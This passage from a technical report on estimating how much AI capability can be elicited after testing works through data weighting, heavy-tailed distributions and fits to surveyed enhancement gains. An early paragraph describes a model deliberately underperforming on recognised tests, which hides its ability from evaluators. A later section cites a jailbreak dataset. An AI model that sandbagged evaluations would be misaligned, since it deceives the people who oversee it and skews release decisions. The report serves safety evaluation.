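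The case for a large overhang is strongest for work that is hard to check. A computer can grade a program or a mathematical answer thousands of times during training, but it can't so easily grade the management of a small business or advice on a laboratory problem. Developers have also tuned their models less for such work than for programming, so small gains in programming may be a poor guide to the gains possible in hard-to-check work.

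One proposed way to limit this uncertainty is to assume that a model could do as well on hard-to-check work as it does on the tasks it was trained for. If a model completes eight-hour programming tasks but only one-hour laboratory planning tasks, the developer would allow for an eightfold gain in the length of planning tasks it can complete. This will often be too cautious, because the model may lack the necessary knowledge. But it isn't a strict upper limit, since the programming score may be too low, and an hour of one kind of work need not be as hard as an hour of the other.

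Small gains in testing are even less reassuring if a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. A better prompt or scaffold may fail to recover the hidden ability, and the evaluator would then see the same small gain as for a model with no further ability to elicit.

### Giving old data less weight

Dropping every old case would leave an analyst with very few gains, many of them from a single benchmark. Counting every case equally would let outdated models dominate the estimate. A compromise is to reduce a case's weight as it ages:

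weight = 2^(−a/h)

Here a is the age of the case in months and h is a half-life the analyst chooses. With a half-life of 12 months, a year-old case counts half as much as a new one, and a three-year-old case counts one-eighth as much.

Suppose a record contains ten three-year-old gains that average 30-fold, six one-year-old gains that average 10-fold, and four new gains that average 4-fold. (These numbers are invented, and the averages are geometric means.) The table also gives the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average.

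| Treatment of old cases | Average gain | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all but the new cases | 4-fold | 4 |
| Half-life of 6 months | 5.4-fold | 7 |
| Half-life of 12 months | 7.6-fold | 12 |
| Half-life of 24 months | 10-fold | 17 |
| Count all cases equally | 14-fold | 20 |

The half-life changes the average by almost a factor of two, so the analyst needs a reason for choosing it. One option is to hide the newest gains, predict them from the older ones using several half-lives, and keep the half-life that predicts best. With only four new cases, the best half-life will be uncertain, so it is safer to report the estimate for a range of half-lives. In partial pooling, the effective number of cases can replace the plain count, so that a group of mostly old cases has less influence.

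Weighting reduces the effect of a trend but doesn't remove it. In the example, gains are falling, so even the weighted averages are above the newest figure of 4-fold. For longer runs, where gains appear to be rising, the weighted average would be too low. An analyst with enough data can estimate the trend directly by including release date in the statistical model, preferably using log-odds or hard tasks so that a ceiling on scores isn't mistaken for a decline in gains.

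Age is also only a rough proxy for relevance. METR's 8-point gain on the tuned GPT-4 dates from 2024, but it may be a better comparison for a finished product than a 2026 gain on a raw or lightly tuned model. An analyst can instead weight each case by how similar its starting model is to the new model in tuning and ability. The analyst should set this rule before looking at the gains, because it is easy to find a reason to call an inconvenient case out of date.

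## Lognormal, heavy-tailed and mixed distributions

An analyst can estimate the average gain by choosing and weighting past cases, but a release decision depends more on how often gains far exceed that average. Few records contain enough large gains to estimate that frequency by counting, so the analyst has to assume a distribution. Two distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary gains can give very different probabilities for extreme ones.

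Suppose half of all past gains exceed 5-fold and one in ten exceeds 50-fold. (These numbers are invented.) A lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution can both match those two facts:

| Gain larger than | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 20-fold | 22% | 19% |
| 50-fold | 10% | 10% |
| 500-fold | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5,000-fold | 0.006% | 0.4% |

A 5,000-fold gain is more than 60 times as likely under the Pareto as under the lognormal. The average gain is 25-fold under the lognormal and infinite under the Pareto.

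### Many small gains multiplied together

A gain X is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is:

f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π))

A lognormal distribution has median e^μ and mean e^(μ + σ²/2), so the mean is far above the median when σ is large. In the table, σ is 1.8 and the mean is five times the median.

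*A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) describes how a lognormal distribution arises when a quantity is repeatedly multiplied by random factors that do not depend on its current size. After many steps, the quantity's logarithm is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Elicitation would work this way if a team made dozens of small improvements, each raising performance by a few percent regardless of the others. The argument fails if there are few steps or if one is much larger than the rest.

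### Growth that stops at a random time

A Pareto distribution has a smallest value k and an exponent α:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/k)^(−α)

Each tenfold increase in x divides the probability by 10^α. In the table, α is 0.7, so the divisor is about 5. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. When the mean is infinite, the sample average never settles, because every so often a new case outweighs all the previous ones.

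The lognormal is also heavy-tailed by the usual definition, because its tail falls more slowly than an exponential's, but its mean and variance are always finite. It is hard to tell apart from a Pareto distribution in data. A Pareto density is a straight line on log-log axes, and Mitzenmacher shows that a lognormal with a large σ looks nearly straight over several orders of magnitude.

Reed and Hughes (2003), in *Power-Law Distributions from Exponential Processes*, show that if a quantity grows exponentially at rate g and stops at a random time, with a constant chance s of stopping per unit of time, its final size has a Pareto distribution with α = s/g. Suppose elicitation doubles a model's gain every three months until people lose interest, which takes six months on average. Then g is 0.23 a month, s is 0.17 a month and α is about 0.7. If interest lasted only three months on average, α would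 be 1.4 and the mean would be finite instead of infinite.

However, a forecast for a fixed period cuts off this tail. After one year, a gain that doubles every three months has reached 16-fold at most, and about 14% of models would reach that limit. The Pareto distribution appears only when an analyst mixes models that people have worked on for very different lengths of time. Mitzenmacher describes the same effect for random growth, where mixing items of different ages can give a distribution with a lognormal body and a power-law tail. Recording how long each past model had been available therefore removes one possible cause of a heavy tail.

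A lognormal process can also produce a Pareto distribution if its values have a minimum. In one of Mitzenmacher's examples, a person's income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, but cannot fall below a minimum m. In the long run, the chance that income exceeds x is about m/x, which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1. This is a poor model of elicitation because it requires frequent losses to balance the growth, and a team that keeps its best version discards harmful changes.

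### Enhancements that usually do nothing

Some enhancements have no effect on most tasks and a large effect on a few. A mixed distribution represents this with a spike at no gain and a separate distribution for the cases that do gain. If q is the share of cases with a gain and Y is the size of the gain in those cases, then for any x of at least 1:

P(X > x) = q × P(Y > x)

Prompts with solved examples fit this description. Eli and Joel recorded a compute-equivalent gain of about 26 for this technique on a collection of language tests. Of the eight other gains they recorded for it, six were between 1 and 2, and two were above 200. If the six count as 1.5 and the two as 200, a single lognormal fitted to these eight has a median of about 5, which is not close to any of them and would wrongly suggest that the technique is moderately useful everywhere.

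The spike also matters less when someone can try several techniques. If ten independent techniques each have a 75% chance of doing nothing on a task, the chance that all ten do nothing is about 6%. The analyst then needs the distribution of the best result.

### The best of many attempts

If n techniques have independent gains and each has probability F(x) of staying below x, the probability that all of them stay below x is F(x)^n. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest gain. For the two distributions in the first table, the results are:

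| Techniques tried | Median best gain, lognormal | Median best gain, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74-fold | 89-fold |
| 100 | 420-fold | 2,300-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,600-fold | 61,000-fold |

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, explains the difference. The largest of n Pareto draws has a power-law tail with the same α, and its typical size grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The largest of n lognormal draws grows more slowly, and its distribution, once rescaled, approaches the thinner-tailed Gumbel distribution. If the quantity has an upper limit, the largest draw approaches that limit as n grows.

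Headroom often depends on the best result, because outsiders will keep whatever works. Suppose an evaluator keeps the best of 10 techniques and outsiders later keep the best of 100. The outsiders' median best result is about 6 times the evaluator's under the lognormal and 26 times under the Pareto. These ratios are probably too high for real elicitation, because gains on the same model are not independent.

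### Why the tail depends on the unit

Gains in percentage points cannot have a heavy tail because a score cannot exceed 100%, but compute-equivalent gains can because their upper limit varies between benchmarks. In the process-supervision example, where 200 times the compute added 20 points to a score of 52%, the straight-line formula gives a maximum gain of 200^(48/20), or about 330,000. If the same extra compute had added only 5 points, the maximum would have been about 10²².

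### Power laws in repeated sampling

Researchers have both observed and explained a power law in the gains from repeated sampling, one way of improving performance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) analysed attempts by Pythia, a family of open language models, at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. A problem counted as solved if any of k attempts succeeded.

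If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Yet across the whole set, the average success rate followed a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When most problems are solved, the left side is roughly the share still unsolved. The power law comes from differences in difficulty between problems. If p were 0.5 for every problem, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten attempts would leave 9% and a hundred would leave 1%, because the hardest problems take many more attempts to solve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

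A separate dataset of jailbreak attempts supports the explanation. Every prompt worked on one model, Llama 3 8B, within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no cluster of prompts with very low success rates. The model's average success rate improved faster than any power law.

The heavy tail here is in the difficulty of the problems, while the score stays bounded. A problem with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and this number has a Pareto tail with exponent b. A model may therefore still have headroom long after progress seems to have slowed, because it can keep solving a few more tasks with extra attempts. If b is 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. The result does not imply that a new scaffold or round of fine-tuning will occasionally bring an enormous gain, because k attempts can multiply the success rate on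 any task by at most k, and those enhancements change p, which the study held fixed.

An evaluator can still use the result to forecast the benefit of more sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculated the power law from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this gave about one-tenth the relative error of fitting a line to the success curve. The method may work less well on tasks chosen for a safety test. They suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because striking patterns attract more attention.

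### A few large innovations in training

The lognormal explanation requires that no single improvement dominate, and the history of training methods does not fit that condition well. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

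On a logarithmic scale, the transformer supplied 72% of the progress and the better balance 16%. Most of the smaller changes the researchers tested gave gains of less than 1.5-fold. When one term supplies most of a sum, the central limit theorem gives little reason to expect a normal distribution. The chance of a large total is then mostly the chance of another innovation as large as the transformer.

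The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to the far larger training runs of 2023. The two main innovations still accounted for more than half of the logarithmic gain when the researchers varied a key scaling assumption by 25% in either direction. One very large gain among many small ones would be unsurprising under a Pareto distribution, but a wide lognormal or a mixed distribution could also produce it.

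These results also concern innovations in architecture and training, while headroom depends on what can be improved in an existing model. The two changes that made the record so uneven, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a new balance between model size and data, can't be made with a prompt or a short round of fine-tuning. Gundlach and colleagues left scaffolds out of the study. Their result is a reason to consider rare, large gains after training, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

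### When the tail dominates expected loss

Expected loss is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If losses grow faster than probabilities shrink, the sum has no limit. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this can happen even when the underlying distribution has a thin tail.

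Weitzman's model treats future economic growth as normally distributed, with a spread that people must estimate from a finite number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The value of an extra unit of consumption also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these make its expected value infinite, however many observations there are. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

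The same reasoning applies to gains. Suppose their logarithms are normal with a known mean, and an analyst with no strong prior view about the spread estimates it from ten cases. For the analyst, the chance of a gain more than four estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 32,000 if the estimate were exact. The analyst's expected gain is infinite, although the true lognormal distribution has a finite mean, because ten cases cannot rule out very wide spreads, and these dominate the average.

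Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that the expectation is infinite only under the implausible assumption that an extra unit of consumption can be worth an infinite amount, rather than just a great deal, to someone near starvation. If that value has an upper bound, the expectation is finite even with a fat tail. The economist Nordhaus likewise ties infinite expected loss to the combination of a fat tail and unlimited exposure.

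Weitzman had anticipated this reply and argued that a bound removes the infinity but leaves an answer that depends on where the bound lies. The distributions in the first table illustrate the point. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to the gain up to some cap and then stays constant. The expected loss, in the same units as the gain, is:

| Cap on the loss | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 37 |
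| 10,000 | 25 | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 320 |

The cap largely determines the expected loss under the Pareto but hardly affects it under the lognormal. An analyst who uses the Pareto therefore cannot justify the expected loss without justifying the cap.

A release decision often involves a simpler loss, in which serious harm becomes possible once the model crosses a danger threshold. If the harm is a fixed amount L, the expected loss is L times the chance of crossing, which is finite under any distribution. Which distribution gives the higher expected loss depends on the threshold. If crossing takes a 500-fold gain, the Pareto's expected loss is four times the lognormal's, but if a 20-fold gain is enough, the lognormal's is slightly higher (22% of L against 19%). Pindyck found similarly that in climate policy, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed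 one if the value of consumption is bounded. Comparing distributions at the threshold is therefore more useful than asking which has the heavier tail.

### Hard limits on a model's gains

The gains may also have an upper limit. Eli and Joel argue that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that made GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They conclude that GPT-2's gain on this task must be below four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold. They call the example an "intuition pump" and offer no experiment to support it.

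The claim is plausible if the cost of the enhancements is limited. Eli and Joel count a technique as an enhancement only if its one-time cost is at most 10% of the original training cost and it multiplies the cost of each answer by at most 100. With unlimited further training, the result would in effect be a new model. The limit also assumes that the scaffold doesn't solve the problems for the model. A program that passed each problem to GPT-4 would remove the limit, and strong models have already written scaffolds whose ordinary code solved most of one benchmark for a weaker model. A safety evaluator has to decide what outside help a realistic attacker would have before treating any limit as firm.

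A limit of 10,000-fold makes the expected gain finite under any distribution, but it may barely affect a decision about a lower threshold. Removing every gain above 10,000-fold from the Pareto in the first table reduces the chance of a 500-fold gain only from 2% to 1.8%, so the analyst still needs to know the shape of the distribution below the limit.

A model whose limit lies below the danger threshold has no chance of reaching it, whatever the distribution of past gains. GPT-2 would be such a model if the danger began at GPT-4's level of competitive programming and the claim about GPT-2 is right. This argument doesn't work for a new model that already scores just below the threshold. For models in between, Eli and Joel expect the limit to depend on the model's existing abilities and on how much extra training compute helps with the task. Applying today's techniques to an older model, as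 suggested for the overhang dispute, could also help locate the limit, but a plateau would only show the limit of the techniques known so far.

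## Fitting a distribution to the recorded gains

The Davidson survey has enough gains to fit a distribution, but too few to show which distribution is right. The thirteen techniques with a headline figure in the survey's summary are enough to work through the calculation:

- Toolformer 20, WebGPT 13 and RETRO 43
- solved examples 26 and chain of thought 9
- the LATS agent 10
- verifiers 26, process supervision 8 and AlphaCode's six techniques 6
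- Minerva's fine-tuning 67, Orca 10, self-written puzzles 22 and InstructGPT 3,900

The calculation is only an illustration. Each figure is the gain from one technique over its own baseline, so the results are not estimates of headroom. The calculation also begins by treating every figure as exact, although most are lower bounds.

### Two curves through thirteen points

To fit a lognormal distribution, an analyst takes the natural logarithm of each gain and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, which are 3.24 and 1.67. The median gain is e^3.24, or about 25. The logarithm of 100 is 4.61, which is (4.61 − 3.24)/1.67 = 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 21% of its probability above that point, which is the fitted chance of a gain above 100-fold.

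InstructGPT's 3,900 greatly affects this result. Without it, the mean of the logarithms falls to 2.82 and the standard deviation to 0.73. The median is then about 17, and a 100-fold gain is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the fitted distribution gives only a 0.7% chance of a larger gain.

For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 6, the smallest value in the set, the best-fitting exponent is:

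α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/6)

The sum is 18.78 for all thirteen gains, so α is 13/18.78, or 0.69. The chance of a gain above 100-fold is (100/6)^(−0.69), or 14%. Without InstructGPT, α is 12/12.31, or 0.98, and the chance is 6%. Both exponents are below 1, so both fitted means are infinite.

| Fit | Median | Above 100-fold | Above 1,000-fold | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, all thirteen | 25 | 21% | 1.4% | 102 |
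| Lognormal, without InstructGPT | 17 | 0.7% | 1 in 90 million | 22 |
| Pareto, all thirteen | 16 | 14% | 2.9% | infinite |
| Pareto, without InstructGPT | 12 | 6% | 0.7% | infinite |

The two curves without InstructGPT differ by a factor of nine at 100-fold and by a factor of about 600,000 at 1,000-fold. The lower estimate at 1,000-fold, 1 in 90 million, is not credible because it treats the mean and spread estimated from twelve values as exact. Allowing for error in both, with the standard formula for predicting a new value from a normal sample, raises it to about 1 in 9,000, which is still only a sixtieth of the Pareto's figure.

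### Why thirteen points cannot settle the shape

The formula for α comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Their exponent is larger by 1 because they define it from the density. The standard error of α is roughly α/√n, which is 0.19 for all thirteen gains. The chance of a 1,000-fold gain is 2.9% at the fitted α, 1.1% if α is one standard error higher, and 7.7% if it is one standard error lower. The upper end of a two-standard-error range for α is 1.08, so the data do not establish that the mean is infinite. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least about 50 observations for a reliable exponent.

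They recommend two tests of shape. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of the data below each value and the share that the fitted curve predicts, then compares it with the gaps in artificial samples drawn from that kind of curve. For the Pareto fit to all thirteen gains, the largest gap is 0.13, well below the limit of about 0.26 for rejecting the curve. The lognormal fails, with a gap of 0.26 against a limit of about 0.21. But both curves pass without InstructGPT, so the case against the lognormal depends on that single value, which overstates its technique's benefit.

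Passing a test for a power law is also weak evidence when the sample is small. In trials with artificial data, Clauset and colleagues found that samples of 100 or fewer values typically passed whether they came from a power law, a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

Their second test compares two curves directly by adding up the differences in log-likelihood:

R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)]

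Here p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the two fitted curves. A positive R favours the first curve, but R could be positive by chance. The test therefore divides R by √n times the standard deviation of the individual differences and treats the result as a draw from a standard normal distribution.

Both curves have to cover the same range, because an ordinary lognormal puts some of its probability below 6, where the Pareto puts none, and would lose the comparison for that reason alone. When both are restricted to gains above 6, the best-fitting lognormal for all thirteen gains widens until it coincides with the Pareto, so the test is an exact tie. Without InstructGPT, the data are about three times as likely under the lognormal (R = −1.11). Dividing R by √12 × 0.35 gives −0.92, and chance alone would produce a difference that large 36% of the time. Clauset and colleagues draw a conclusion only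 when that figure is below 10%.

More data may help less than expected in telling a lognormal from a power law. "Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 real datasets and could rule out the lognormal in favour of a power law for only one. It couldn't separate the two for the populations of American cities, even though the tail alone contained about 580 cities. In such cases, it advises looking for a reason to expect one shape. For elicitation, the reasons conflict, since many small improvements multiplied together suggest a lognormal, while rare large innovations suggest a heavier-tailed distribution.

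### Treating lower bounds as lower bounds

The survey's summary gives ten of the thirteen figures as lower bounds. Only the values for process supervision (8), AlphaCode (6) and Orca (10) are approximate point estimates. Treating the lower bounds as exact values makes the fitted gains too small.

The standard correction treats exact values and lower bounds differently in the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a given curve. An exact value contributes the curve's density at that value, and a lower bound contributes the probability of exceeding that bound. For the Pareto, this replaces n in the formula with the number of exact values, so α falls from 13/18.78 (0.69) to 3/18.78 (0.16). The lognormal has no such formula, but a computer can find its best fit numerically.

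| Fit | Above 100-fold, bounds as exact | Above 100-fold, corrected | Above 1,000-fold, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, all thirteen | 21% | 71% | 45% |
| Lognormal, without InstructGPT | 0.7% | 41% | 5% |
| Pareto, all thirteen | 14% | 64% | 44% |
| Pareto, without InstructGPT | 6% | 50% | 29% |

These corrected figures are much too high to believe. Under the Pareto fit to all thirteen, a gain recorded as "more than 26" would have a median of about 2,000. The correction uses only the fact that the true gain is higher than the bound, and ignores how the bound was found. Davidson and colleagues looked for the largest model that each enhanced model could beat, so the true gain may be only slightly above the bound. With AlphaCode, for example, the smaller model with all six techniques solved 7.5% of problems, while a larger model without them, trained with about six times as much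 compute, solved 6.7%. These scores are close, so the gain is probably not far above 6.

An analyst can also use such margins to set an upper bound. A gain known to lie between a and b contributes P(X > a) − P(X > b) to the likelihood, which keeps the fit from putting unsupported probability on enormous gains. As a rough check, suppose the true gain was twice the bound in all ten cases. The lognormal then gives a 32% chance of exceeding 100-fold and a 4% chance of exceeding 1,000-fold, while the Pareto gives 24% and 8%. These probabilities are moderately higher than those from treating the bounds as exact, and more credible than those from the full correction.

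### The most favourable benchmark

Choosing the best result for each technique biases the fit in the opposite direction. Researchers may test a technique where they expect it to work well. Davidson and colleagues then generally kept the highest gain from each benchmark and put prominent results in their summary.

The survey itself contains enough lower figures to show how much this matters. Six of the thirteen techniques did much worse on some other task:

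| Technique | Headline gain | Lowest usable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 20 | 1 |
| RETRO | 43 | 1 |
| Solved examples | 26 | 2 |
| Chain of thought | 9 | 1.2 |
| Minerva's fine-tuning | 67 | 5 |
| InstructGPT | 3,900 | 1 |

Substituting these figures lowers the lognormal's median from 25 to about 5 and the chance of a gain above 100-fold from 21% to 0.6%. This overcorrects, since nobody would choose a technique for the task it helps least. The headline figures are also not always the highest available. LATS has a very uncertain estimate of 400 on multi-step questions, and Minerva has one of 1,700 on hard mathematics problems. Using those two in place of 10 and 67 raises the chance of a gain above 100-fold to 35%.

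An analyst can avoid much of this by choosing a kind of benchmark before looking at the gains. If that leaves too few cases, the analyst can include every reported benchmark and give each one its own term in the model.

### Studies and failures missing from the record

Selective publication removes techniques whose measured gains were too small to be worth a paper. This raises the median, but the effect on the chance of an extreme gain is less obvious, because cutting off the lower end of the distribution also makes it look narrower than it is.

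Suppose nobody publishes a gain below 6. The lognormal that best fits the twelve values without InstructGPT, given that cut-off, has a lower median (about 10 instead of 17) but a wider spread (a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 0.73). The chance that a technique, published or not, exceeds 100-fold rises from 0.7% to about 1.1%. With all thirteen values, the calculation gives no usable answer because the best-fitting lognormal widens without limit, as it did in the likelihood test.

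Published gains are also subject to the winner's curse. A measured gain includes luck, and papers are more likely to appear when the luck was good, so published gains tend to exceed what the same technique would achieve in a repeat. Partial pooling reduces this bias by pulling each gain toward the average. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found in simulations that when this kind of correction assumed normally distributed effects and the true effects were very heavy-tailed, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones, because the method shrank large real effects along with lucky ones. Pulling InstructGPT's 3,900 most of the way to 17 would therefore be a mistake if a few techniques really are that powerful, though it would be right if the figure is mostly error.

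Controlled experiments avoid the problem by testing techniques that researchers chose without knowing the results. Most of the training changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested themselves brought only small gains. This is some reason to suspect that the figures are too high in a survey where many gains exceed 5.

The survey also lacks techniques that failed completely. In a mixed distribution, these make up the spike at no gain, and the analyst cannot estimate the size of the spike without them. If one technique had failed for every one in the survey, the lognormal's 21% would fall to about 10%, and if nine had failed for every one, it would fall to 2%.

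Research logs can supply the missing failures. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent proposed and tested changes to an image classifier, raising its accuracy by 27 percentage points. The first change it accepted produced about four-fifths of that gain. In a later stage it tried many ideas, but few worked, and those added almost nothing. A paper reporting only the accepted changes would leave out most of that effort. The agent was designing a new model, so its success rate does not transfer to elicitation, but evaluators could keep a similar log of every prompt, tool and scaffold they try. The log would give the number of attempts and the success rate, which an analyst needs to estimate the best result from many techniques.

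### Repeated results from one method

The formulas above also assume thirteen independent observations, but five of the gains (Toolformer, WebGPT, solved examples, verifiers and InstructGPT) were measured against GPT-3 models, and two more against PaLM models. Sharing models makes the standard errors too small, but it does not shift the estimate in a predictable direction.

Entering several results for one technique does the same and can also change the fit. Toolformer has a gain above 20 on three kinds of task. Listing all three instead of one adds two values near the middle, which lowers the estimated chance of a gain over 100-fold from 21% to 18% without any new evidence about how much techniques differ.

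*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured how similar the gains from repeated training runs are. For one base model with eight runs, 45% of the variance in a single run's gains came from differences between problems that appeared in every run. By the usual formula for correlated observations, eight runs on one problem then carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.45), or 1.9, independent results. The measured ability to predict a new run's gains rose from 0.54 with one earlier run to 0.62 with two, but reached only 0.67 with seven. An analyst should average such repeats into one case, or add a term to the model for their shared variation.

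The opposite problem is recording several steps as one case. InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain is the product of two estimates by Davidson and colleagues, who put fine-tuning on human demonstrations at more than a 30-fold increase in compute and further training on human preferences at more than another 130-fold. Recording these steps separately gives fourteen gains, and the fitted lognormal has a median of 20 and only a 3% chance of exceeding 100-fold. The product is relevant if an outsider would apply both steps together, and the separate figures are relevant if each case is supposed to be a single technique. The choice changes the answer sevenfold, so the analyst has to make it consistently for every entry.

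### Fitting without choosing one shape

No test can pick the right curve from these data, so a practical method should depend less on which curve is chosen. The table compares four methods, again treating bounds as exact so that only the method changes.

| Method | Above 100-fold, all gains | Above 100-fold, without InstructGPT | Above 1,000-fold, all gains | Above 1,000-fold, without InstructGPT |
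|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of lognormal and Pareto | 17% | 4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Student-t distribution on log gains | 5% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, with recorded gains capped at 100 | 3% | 0.7% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Lognormal on gains adjusted by expert judgement | 0.3% | 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The simplest approach is to give each curve a weight and average the probabilities accordingly, which keeps the heavier tail in the estimate without treating it as certain. The weights matter most at high thresholds, where the average is almost entirely the Pareto's probability multiplied by its weight. With InstructGPT excluded, even a 10% weight on the Pareto gives a 0.07% chance of a 1,000-fold gain, thousands of times the probability under the lognormal alone. The analyst has to set the weights partly by judgement, because the curves' likelihoods are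 too close to determine them.

The Student-t distribution has a setting, called the degrees of freedom, that controls how heavy its tails are. The table uses a value of 3. Fitted to the logarithms of the gains, the distribution allows an occasional extreme value without widening the whole curve. In this fit, InstructGPT has about a twentieth of the weight of a value near the middle. Leaving it out therefore changes the estimated chance of a gain above 100-fold by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 28 for the lognormal.

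Companies that test changes to their websites face a similar problem. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) models the true value of such changes with a Student-t distribution because a normal distribution cannot explain the heavy tail of recorded improvements. The newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes an abstract that reports "extremely fat tails" in experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Website changes are a distant comparison for elicitation, but they show that a normal distribution can fit poorly even with far more data.

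Thirteen values are too few to determine the degrees of freedom, so the analyst should try several settings. The gain itself again has an infinite mean, so the method can estimate the chance of crossing a threshold but not the average gain.

Capping recorded gains (winsorizing) is convenient, but the choice of cap is arbitrary and changes the estimate. A cap of 100 gives a 3% chance of a gain above 100-fold, a cap of 1,000 gives 13%, and no cap gives 21%. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) found the same problem in experiments at eBay. Estimates could change rapidly with the cap, and their standard errors were always lower than those of a method that modelled the tail. Capping the fitted curve at a gain the model could not exceed is more defensible, though a limit of 10,000-fold lowers the Pareto's chance of a 1,000-fold gain only from 2.9%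 to 2.3%.

Expert judgement can use information that a formula leaves out, such as how narrow a benchmark is. Eli and Joel excluded Minerva and adjusted the other twelve gains to what they might be on an average task. They reduced the gain for InstructGPT from 3,900 to 30, for the self-written puzzles from 22 to 5, and for RETRO from 43 to 2, but raised the gain for LATS from 10 to 20. A lognormal fitted to their values has a median of 8. They call the adjustments ad hoc. An average over tasks can also hide the cases a safety evaluator cares about, since a technique that multiplies hacking ability by 100 and does nothing else would have a modest average gain. For a specific domain, Eli and Joel recommend analysing that domain's benchmarks as closely as possible.

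The Student-t fit is the best starting point of the four for a small record with one extreme value, because it keeps that value without letting it determine the result. It does not correct for lower bounds or biased selection, which have to be handled separately.

### What to report

A single probability or a mean from a record like this would be misleading. The analyst should report the chance of crossing the developer's actual threshold under at least three curves, with and without the most influential gain. The analyst should also publish a list of the gains, stating for each one whether it is exact or a bound, which benchmark it came from, which other results used the same models, and how many techniques the researchers tried and abandoned.

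For these thirteen gains, the central estimate of the probability that a gain exceeds 100-fold would be about 3% to 5%, from the Student-t fits. The report should give the wider range of 0.7% to 21% alongside it and explain that the upper end comes almost entirely from InstructGPT. It should also list the two largest corrections separately, because they move the estimate in opposite directions and their sizes are too uncertain to combine. Doubling the lower bounds raises the lognormal estimate to 32%, and using each technique's least favourable benchmark lowers it to 0.6%.

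The shape of the curve matters only if a developer's decision would change within that range. In that case, an evaluator can learn more from a few new measurements than from fitting another curve to the same thirteen numbers. The most useful measurements would be exact gains for one current model on benchmarks chosen in advance, with the failures included.

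## How gains accumulate in the months after release

The distributions fitted so far describe one gain at a time. People who keep working with a model can add one gain after another, so an estimate of its headroom needs to specify both the size of the total gain and the date by which it is expected. Most records of AI progress are of little use for estimating that timing, because the models improved along with the tools around them.

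### Three curves

Write C(m, e) for the score that a model released at time m reaches with the enhancements available at time e. Over a period t, three different comparisons are possible:

- newer enhancements on the same model: C(m, m) to C(m, m + t)
- a newer model with the same enhancements: C(m, m) to C(m + t, m)
- a newer model with newer enhancements: C(m, m) to C(m + t, m + t)

Only the first measures accumulation, and it is the one that matters for an open or stolen model, whose weights stay the same while outsiders improve everything around them.

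The curves can be far apart, as on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. To score a level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the AI needs and squares the result, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. ARC Prize tests models in a deliberately plain scaffold. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a richer one that logs every move and lets the model search the log with its own code.

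| Model | ARC Prize's plain scaffold | PRO-LONG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 46.82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 98.33% |

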